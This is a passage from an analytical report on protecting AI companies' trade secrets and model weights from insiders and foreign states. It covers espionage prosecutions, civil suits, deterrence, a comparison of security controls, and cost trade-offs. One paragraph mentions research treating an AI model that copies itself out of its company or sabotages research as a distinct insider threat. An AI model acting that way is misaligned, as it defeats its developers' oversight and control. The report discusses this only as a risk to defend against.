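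A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 is meant to make economic espionage much easier to prove. It would treat any organization based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as controlled by its government, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Cornyn, Cotton Introduce Stop PRC Economic Espionage Act* (2026). Its sponsors argue that Chinese law already obliges every company to serve the state. Ritti (2026), in *Congress takes aim at familiar foil in US economic espionage prosecutions*, reports that nearly three decades of cases show how hard the current elements of the crime are to prove.

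The bill would have made Ding's case much easier for prosecutors, who could have relied on his plans for his own Chinese company. It would also let them bring espionage charges against an engineer who stole for a private startup in Shanghai and never spoke to an official. It wouldn't help them with theft for a Saudi venture like the one Alfozan allegedly discussed.

### Fifteen years and three days

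The Justice Department's longest attempt to punish a state-owned company ended in July 2026. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, prosecutors said Chinese officials wanted DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and turned to Walter Liew, an engineer in California. Liew allegedly recruited DuPont employees and, between 1998 and 2011, signed contracts worth about $28 million with companies in the Chinese state-owned Pangang Group.

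Prosecutors indicted Liew in 2011. A jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to fifteen years.

The case against the Pangang companies, which prosecutors charged in 2012, took much longer. For years the companies argued that nobody had properly delivered the summons. A judge repeatedly agreed, because handing the papers to an American affiliate didn't satisfy the rules. The rules changed in 2016, partly because of this case. The companies then claimed foreign states' immunity, which an appeals court denied them in 2021 and again in 2025. Espionage charges and immunity depend on different definitions of state control, so a company can meet the definition for an espionage charge without qualifying for immunity.

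The trial began on 7 July. Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that defended Pangang, says it lasted three days. On 13 July the government asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, without giving a reason, and she did so the same day. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026) quotes Ryan, a lawyer at the firm, calling it "highly unusual" for the government to give up once a case has reached a jury. He also commented on late disclosure by the government.

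The man who lived in California received a long sentence, but the state-owned companies that allegedly paid him were never sentenced. This is only one abandoned trial, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter a foreign government by prosecuting its companies.

### Suing an employee who leaves

Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court without waiting for prosecutors. The owner can seek damages, which a judge can double if the theft was willful, and an order to stop the thief using the secret. In extreme cases a court can have the stolen material seized before the defendant knows about the lawsuit. The owner has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and it doesn't matter whether a government was involved.

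Companies sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act far more often than prosecutors bring criminal trade secret charges. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* reports more than 9,500 cases under the act in ten years. JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports a record of more than 1,500 federal trade secret cases of all kinds in 2025. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Intellectual Property Rights Cases Filed* counts only 774 under the act in the year to September 2025, probably because the courts list each case under a single main subject.

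Damages for trade secret theft can be very large. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, though the court later cut the award to about $544 million. In another case, a jury award of $452 million fell to $59 million. Such awards may deter a competitor that does business in the United States, but they are less likely to deter an engineer who couldn't pay them or an intelligence service that would refuse to.

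An injunction is more useful against a departing employee. xAI got one against Xuechen Li five days after it sued. But the act doesn't let a judge stop someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not just that they know one. The order against Li went unusually far in limiting his work for competitors, but xAI had logs and an alleged written admission to support it.

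California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, also refuses to enforce non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for a set time. Since 2024, an employer there can be liable for even trying to use one. California's courts have rejected the argument that an employee's new job will inevitably lead them to reveal the old employer's secrets. A researcher who knows a secret training method can therefore join a rival immediately, and the old employer has little basis to sue unless it can show misuse. The same rule lets that employer hire from its competitors, which may explain why AI companies complain about it so little.

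Whistleblowers have some protection because an employee can disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected crime. If a company's confidentiality agreement with an employee doesn't mention this right, the company can't collect doubled damages or legal fees from that employee.

### Security controls as evidence

A trade secret case, criminal or civil, fails if the owner didn't take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Courts look at confidentiality agreements, labels, locked rooms, and limits on who could see the material. In a case about tire machinery, an appeals court accepted Goodyear's fence, checkpoint, ban on photographs, and secrecy agreements for visitors and suppliers as reasonable measures. The court added that a company doesn't have to hide machines from its own employees who need them for their work.

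Ordinary security controls can therefore help a company win in court even when they fail to prevent a theft. A short access list helps show that the company treated a file as secret. A label makes it harder for the thief to plead ignorance, and a signed exit certificate like Li's can be the basis of a claim. Google's records of network activity didn't stop Ding, but they gave investigators enough evidence to bring charges, according to FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), which the think tank published before the acquittal.

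Weak controls can also help a defendant, as Ding's lawyers hoped when they attacked Google's. OpenAI might face similar questions about its shared repository.

Goodyear's fence is much weaker protection than RAND's SL3 requires, so a company whose lawyers are satisfied with its security may still be easy for a spy to rob. Going to court also risks exposing the secret, because the company has to describe it to prove that it owned one, though judges can keep the description confidential.

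### How often thieves go to prison

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) counts 276 defendants in 190 cases between 1996 and 2020, or about eleven people a year for the whole American economy. The pace doesn't seem to have picked up since. *Theft of trade secrets*, from TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, lists six prosecutions and three convictions under section 1832 for part of fiscal 2026.

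Searle (2012), in *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets*, studied the 147 defendants charged up to 2008 and found that 76 percent were insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors. Thirty-two were foreign nationals, and courts convicted only one of them of economic espionage. Searle concluded that economic espionage was either rarer than ordinary trade secret theft or harder to detect.

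Most published studies combine economic espionage and trade secret theft, so there is no good conviction rate for either crime. Sentences for both vary widely. For economic espionage, Xiaoqing Zheng, who stole GE's turbine secrets, got two years and Liew got fifteen. For trade secret theft, Ding got a day less than a year, while a woman who tried to sell Coca-Cola's secrets to Pepsi got eight years.

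Kim's earlier *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) gives averages for a sample of 187 defendants charged under the act between 1997 and 2015. Court records don't list ethnicity, so the study inferred it from names.

| Defendants' names | Average sentence if convicted | Probation only | Never proven guilty of a serious crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 11 months | 48% | 11% |
| Chinese | 25 months | 21% | 21% |
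| All Asian, including Chinese | 22 months | 22% | 22% |

Prosecutors may have brought weaker cases against Asian defendants, or bias may have affected how they read the evidence. Kim accepts that a defendant who isn't convicted may still be guilty, and that the data can't rule out real differences in who commits the crime. The last column matters for deterrence as well as fairness, because the threat of prosecution works by making theft riskier than honesty, and prosecuting innocent people narrows that gap.

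Judges also have trouble deciding how serious a theft was. Federal sentencing guidelines depend heavily on the owner's financial loss. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (Lifhits, 2024) criticizes this because the loss is hard to determine and has little to do with national security. Google still has its chip designs, so its loss is hard to estimate. A stolen model might mostly harm people outside the company that trained it, and the company's financial loss would not include that harm.

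### Certainty, severity and speed

Since the eighteenth century, writers on crime have explained deterrence by how likely, how harsh, and how swift punishment is. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research found that people respond much more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. On this evidence, a 20 percent chance of one year in prison should deter more people than a 2 percent chance of ten years, although both average about ten weeks.

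An insider goes to prison for theft only after several steps, each of which can fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company notices half of all thefts and reports half of those, prosecutors take up a fifth of the reports, and 80 percent of those cases end in conviction. The thief's chance of conviction is then 4 percent. If better monitoring lets the company notice 90 percent of thefts, the chance of conviction rises only to about 7 percent, but the chance of losing the job rises from roughly 50 percent to 90 percent, and the company can fire the thief without going to court.

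Searle quotes a judgment that victims' failure to report is probably the main reason there are so few prosecutions. Prosecutors don't have time to take every case they hear about and are most likely to choose those with foreign actors or huge losses, according to Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025). Under the Justice Department's manual, which the law firm Fish & Richardson summarizes, prosecutors should also consider whether a civil lawsuit would be enough. An engineer who takes code from one San Francisco company to another is therefore among the thieves prosecutors have most reason to leave to the civil courts.

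Honest competitors make up for some of this by reporting thieves, as Pepsi did when it was offered Coca-Cola's secrets. A thief who needs an American buyer has to worry that the buyer will call the police, but one who sells to an intelligence service doesn't.

Losing a career is probably the harshest penalty most insiders expect, and it can come quickly. OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li, while a judge sentenced Ding more than four years after he began copying. But a threat can't deter people who don't know about it. Law360 cites a 2013 survey by the security company Symantec in which most employees didn't think using a competitor's trade secrets was a crime. Telling new employees that it is a crime, and that the company reviews its logs, takes almost no effort.

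None of this reaches an intelligence officer who stays in their own country. The officer's employer ordered the theft, so it won't fire the officer for dishonesty, though getting caught abroad may be embarrassing. Xu was an exception because he traveled to Belgium. An American judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison in 2022. In November 2024, after about six and a half years in custody, the United States sent him back to China in an exchange that freed three Americans.

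Xu still faced a serious risk, and other officers will have noticed where he was arrested. A service can respond by meeting its agents in safer countries, which makes operations slower and more expensive. But officers learned from the exchange that their government would bargain for them. The exchange also freed Ji Chaoqun, a former student in Chicago whom Xu's bureau had recruited. A recruited insider who hears of this might feel a little safer, though nobody can count on a trade, and Liew doesn't seem to have been offered one.

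### Charging and sanctioning people out of reach

Kim found 17 defendants who were outside the country when prosecutors publicly charged them. All but one were of Chinese descent. Even an ally may refuse to extradite a defendant. Searle notes that Japan refused in a case about secrets from the Cleveland Clinic.

A public charge can still show companies how a group operates and discourage the person named from traveling. That makes an arrest less likely, so prosecutors who want one do better to keep the indictment sealed, but then they can't use it to warn other victims.

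The best-known evidence that such charges can change behavior comes from hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had dropped sharply since mid-2014.

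The timing fits the indictment better than the agreement, but China was also reorganizing its military in the same period, and some groups may have become harder to see. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, so if the charges helped, the effect didn't last.

The US government can impose sanctions without having a defendant in court. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023, directs the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, major thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The penalties can include frozen assets and visa bans. The Commerce Department can also bar American companies from supplying a foreign firm without a license.

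Those supply restrictions can do real damage. In 2018 the Commerce Department imposed them on Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker accused of using designs stolen from the American company Micron. Jinhua depended on American equipment, and its plans to make memory chips stalled within months. Prosecutors later tried it for economic espionage, and a judge acquitted it in 2024. The restrictions hurt the company far more than the prosecution did.

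An AI company built on stolen methods would still need chips, so cutting off its supply could make the theft worth less, though this is closer to disabling a thief than to deterring one. A startup like Ding's needs foreign investors and suppliers and could suffer badly if it lost them. An intelligence service has no American bank account to freeze, and its government may respond to a chip cutoff by spending more on domestic chips.

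### The missing studies

Hardly anyone has measured whether these laws reduce trade secret theft. In the article closest to such a study here, Searle argues from economics that criminal penalties should help. If thieves face harsher penalties, a competitor has more reason to take a product apart and work out legally how it was made, and owners can spend less on protection. But Searle leaves open how well this works in practice, and found that financial damages were lower in criminal cases than in civil ones.

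Researchers can't count the thefts that companies never notice, and a rise in prosecutions could mean more theft, more reporting or more effort by the FBI. The Economic Espionage Act also took effect nationwide at once, so researchers can't compare states with and without it. In 2013 Congress raised the maximum fine for individuals convicted of economic espionage from $500,000 to $5 million, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021). There are only around eleven defendants a year under both sections of the act combined, so a statistician would have almost no chance of telling whether the higher fine deterred anyone.

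## Where the two sets of controls overlap and where a budget must choose

Courts usually act after a theft, if at all, so an AI company has to rely mostly on its own controls. Some of these work against both employees and foreign intelligence services, so a company can buy them without deciding which is the greater threat. But these controls don't cover every kind of theft, and at least one of them slows research a great deal.

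### Twelve controls compared

The table rates twelve controls against an employee acting alone, an employee recruited by a foreign service, and a state attacking remotely without inside help. The ratings are rough judgments because hardly anyone has tested these controls against real thieves.

| Group | Control | Lone insider | Recruited insider | Remote state attack | Cost in money | Cost in research speed |
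|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Access minimization | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Medium | Small |
| Shared | Compartmentalization | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Medium | Large |
| Shared | Egress limits | Strong for weights | Moderate for weights | Strong for weights | Medium | Small |
| Shared | Two-person approval for copying weights | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Medium |
| Shared | Regular log review | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Medium | Almost none |
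| Insider-only | Departure monitoring | Moderate | Weak | None | Low | None |
| Insider-only | Data-loss prevention on laptops | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Medium | Small |
| Insider-only | Vetting and contact reporting | Weak | Moderate | None | Medium | Small, but hiring takes longer |
| State-only | Isolated networks | Weak | Weak | Strong | High | Large |
| State-only | Supply-chain checks | None | None | Moderate | High | Medium |
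| State-only | Confidential computing | Weak | Weak | Strong, once chips fully support it | High | Small |
| State-only | Shielded rooms | None | Weak | Moderate | High | Medium |

Access minimization helps against both state intelligence services and self-motivated insiders because it limits an account no matter who is using it, though it protects less well against a hacker who finds a flaw in the access system itself. Compartmentalization helps against both for the same reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that even if a state places an agent inside a company at ISL4, the agent can reach only one area of research.

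Egress limits cap how much data can leave the network regardless of who is sending it, though a recruited administrator might be able to raise the limit. With two-person approval, an employee or a hacker with one stolen account needs a second person or a second account. An intelligence service can try to recruit the second person, so the US standards agency NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the people who approve requests. Log review can catch unusual activity by an employee or a hijacked account, but it is weak against a recruited insider who opens only the files their job requires.

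Departure monitoring covers only employees who are leaving, so it does nothing against outside hackers. Data-loss prevention on laptops does little against a hacker who has taken over a server and can send files out from there. Vetting and contact reporting don't affect outsiders either. They work better against an insider recruited by a state than against one who steals on their own initiative, who often has a clean record and no foreign contacts to report.

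Isolated networks are in the state-only group because employees already work inside them. Isolation would have stopped uploads like Ding's, but so would a much cheaper block on personal cloud accounts. Supply-chain checks don't stop an engineer who can copy the file. Confidential computing protects weights from anyone who controls the server, mostly hackers but also a few administrators. Shielded rooms protect against spies who collect signals from outside the building, but a lone employee has easier ways to steal.

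The state-only controls may also protect a company against its own AI models. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company, or to sabotage research, as a distinct kind of insider, and they expect the defenses against it to overlap substantially with those against states. A company that worries about its own models therefore has an extra reason to pay for isolation.

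### How much security slows research

Little has been published on what these controls cost. In its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work in security or related areas, or 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. The standard excluded attacks by employees with access to the weights and by states that specifically targeted Anthropic, so defending against those as well would presumably take more staff.

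The evidence on research speed is mostly personal accounts and predictions. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's stricter compartments had made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, someone who knew the rules complained to the Financial Times that staff had "everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined its approach, so some of the trouble probably came from crudely drawn boundaries and would not affect every company that uses compartments.

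*Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), a post by a staff member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, lists the ways in which defenses against a state would take up researchers' time:

- They would wait for approval to run some experiments or use certain tools, and wait again whenever a false alarm locked them out of their work.
- They couldn't export much data from an experiment, in case it revealed too much about the weights.
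- They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer of other teams' results.
- They would probably enjoy their work less.

The post suggests that safety research may suffer more than other research. Much safety research involves probing the newest model, which a company would guard most closely. This is awkward for people who want strong security because they worry about dangerous AI.

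The post also expects researchers to lose most of the help they get from the newest models. The SL5 draft would avoid part of that loss by running the models inside the isolated network. The models could write and run experiments there before anyone had fully reviewed the code, in confined environments away from the weights. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban externally hosted AI coding assistants, but an AI company can host its own.

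In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) makes the strongest claim about how much security could slow a lab down. He led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy but was writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need protection from state-backed theft within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar.

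Karnofsky works for a company that would bear this burden and had pushed for a year to drop the policy's implied promise to pause. But Karnofsky has taken the problem seriously. RAND thanked him for help with its 2024 report, and he admits to having emphasized the security of weights in the past. The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful. It thinks companies can learn to switch to SL5 within six months if they have spent years preparing. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic hasn't done that preparation.

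Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to burden researchers very little and the burden of ISL3 to be noticeable. They think the top two levels would probably change how the whole company works. At ISL5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

None of these sources gives a percentage. A company could get one by introducing a restriction in some teams a few months before others and comparing how long each group's experiments take from proposal to result.

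### Controls that work against each other

Monitoring works best when investigators can combine many kinds of records. The SL5 draft calls for an insider-threat program that coordinates security staff, lawyers and the personnel department. But a foreign service that broke into the program's records could learn who was in debt, who had quarreled with a manager, what behavior set off an alarm and whether the company suspected its agent.

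The company would do better to keep old logs than to delete them, even though deleting them could limit the damage. Ding copied files for eleven months, and a company that kept only ninety days of logs couldn't reconstruct a theft like that. The company should protect the logs as carefully as its best research, give few people access, and require a second person's approval for any search on a named employee. Health records and counseling notes should stay in separate systems.

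Secrecy inside the company makes odd behavior harder for colleagues to notice. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary coworkers often help uncover a theft, but someone who doesn't know what another team is building can't tell that a colleague has no reason to ask about it. Compartments partly make up for this, because requests across a boundary become rare enough for software to flag.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend rotating people's duties at ISL4, so that a newcomer might spot anything the last person was hiding. But each rotation gives one more person the compartment's secrets, even though compartments are meant to limit how many people know them.

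Heavy surveillance can also cause the resentment that motivates some insiders. Forsyth and colleagues' survey linked a sense of betrayal to willingness to commit fraud or sabotage, but not to willingness to spy. If employees see surveillance as a betrayal, a program meant to catch spies could make fraud and sabotage more likely. No study has tested this at an AI company. The risk is probably lower when the company monitors files and systems than when it reads people's messages for signs of anger.

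Some defenses against states create new openings. One example is writing software in-house, as RAND suggests for SL5. The Apollo post objects that popular public tools have had many users to find their flaws, while a new internal tool has had few. The company would also have to hire more engineers to write the tools, and any of them could insert a flaw on purpose. (Code review reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.)

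Buying equipment from several suppliers has a similar drawback. NIST, whose catalog of controls the SL5 draft builds on, warns that using more kinds of technology adds complexity and can lead to setup mistakes. Even amateurs can exploit such mistakes, so a precaution against one compromised supplier could let in a much less capable attacker.

### Three ways to spend the same money

The following example uses invented figures to show how a company might choose. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance each year of losing $100 million to a self-motivated insider, for an expected loss of $20 million. It also has a chance *p* each year of losing $2 billion to a state. It can afford one of three programs, all of which cost the same:

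- Departure and repository controls cut the insider loss by 50 percent and the state loss by 5 percent. In millions of dollars, they save 10 + 100*p* a year.
- Isolation and supply-chain work cut the insider loss by 10 percent and the state loss by 40 percent, saving 2 + 800*p*.
- Compartmentalization cuts both losses by 30 percent, saving 6 + 600*p*.

Departure and repository controls save as much as compartmentalization when 10 + 100*p* = 6 + 600*p*, or *p* = 0.8 percent. Compartmentalization saves as much as isolation when 6 + 600*p* = 2 + 800*p*, or *p* = 2 percent. The company should therefore choose departure and repository controls if *p* is below 0.8 percent, compartmentalization if it is between 0.8 and 2 percent, and isolation if it is above 2 percent.

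| Yearly chance of theft by a state | Departure and repository controls save | Compartmentalization saves | Isolation and supply-chain work save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10.5 million | $9 million | $6 million |
| 1% | $11 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| 2% | $12 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| 5% | $15 million | $36 million | $42 million |

Nobody can estimate *p* precisely enough to be sure of the answer, because the two thresholds differ by a factor of two and a half and two sensible experts could easily disagree about *p* by a factor of ten. A company might therefore prefer the program that does least badly if its estimate is wrong. At *p* = 5 percent, departure and repository controls save $27 million less than the best program, while compartmentalization saves $6 million less. If *p* is close to zero, compartmentalization saves $4 million less than the best program.

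The thresholds also depend on the size of the losses. If theft by a state would do $20 billion of damage, including harm to people outside the company, the thresholds fall to 0.08 and 0.2 percent. A company that counts only its own losses and a government that counts everyone's could therefore agree that *p* is 0.5 percent and still want different programs. If insiders cost the company $40 million a year instead of $20 million, the thresholds double to 1.6 and 4 percent.

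The middle range where compartmentalization is the best choice depends heavily on how much it reduces losses. If it cut both losses by less than 26 percent, it would never be the best choice, and the company would switch directly from departure and repository controls to isolation at about 1.1 percent.

Slower research could change the result more than any of this. At a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, a 1 percent slowdown costs $10 million, which would wipe out most or all of what any of the programs saves at *p* = 1 percent. If compartmentalization slowed research by 0.2 percent and the other two programs didn't slow it at all, compartmentalization would never come first. Isolation would slow research too, perhaps by more. The company therefore needs to estimate how much each program slows research at least as much as it needs a better estimate of *p*.

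With twice the money, the company could buy two programs. If the second program reduces whatever loss the first leaves, the best pair includes compartmentalization unless *p* is between about 1.05 and 1.2 percent. Below that range, compartmentalization pairs best with departure and repository controls, and above it, with isolation. This favors starting with shared controls, though the result depends on the same invented figures and ignores lost research.

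The example also treats each program as a single purchase, but a real program consists of many small jobs. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting weights, and especially on egress limits, led it to neglect "unsexy" security work, meaning many small improvements that would help against several kinds of attacker. Karnofsky still considered the egress limits a fairly good bet. But the first million dollars spent on routine fixes may prevent more theft than the tenth million spent on a better-known project, whichever program each belongs to.

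### Controls that take years

A company can start reviewing departing employees' downloads within weeks, although splitting a large repository can take much longer, as OpenAI found when it reassigned engineers to security. Many state-only controls take years whatever the company spends:

- Chip features come first, because an AI company has to negotiate them while the chipmaker is still planning the design.
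- Shielded buildings need specialized construction and inspection. At the highest level, they may also need coordination with the government.
- Separate supply chains require the company to find and check new suppliers, and in some markets there are hardly any to find.
- Replacing outside software takes a long time because researchers use so much of it. AI may shorten this work, since the Apollo post expects it to help a lot with finding and fixing flaws. It will do less to speed up construction.

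Some preparation against insiders is slow too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start work early on staff screening and behavior monitoring. The Apollo post adds that employees need time to get used to secrecy, especially in an industry where people enjoy gossiping about their employers' plans.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that reaching SL5 as a whole could take five years of research and development.

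In the budget example, a delay makes isolation look worse at first. If isolation takes three years to have any effect, it protects the company for only two of the next five. If *p* stays constant and the other two programs work immediately, compartmentalization saves more than isolation over those five years, however high *p* is.

The case for starting early therefore depends mostly on expecting the threat to grow. Models that can do AI research would be more valuable to steal, so both *p* and the loss from a theft could rise. A company should judge a control that is slow to build by the threat it expects when the control is ready. If *p* rises from 0.5 percent today to 5 percent in three years, the best purchase will change from departure and repository controls to isolation.

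The company may not have to pay for all of isolation now. Suppose it could spend $6 million to agree on features with a chipmaker, find a site and begin vetting staff, and that doing so would remove the three-year wait. If *p* then rises to 5 percent, an unprepared company could use compartmentalization while it waited, but it would forgo $6 million a year in savings, or $18 million in all. Preparing is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of that rise is more than one in three. If theft by a state would do $20 billion of damage, waiting would cost $288 million, and a chance of about 2 percent would be enough to justify preparing.
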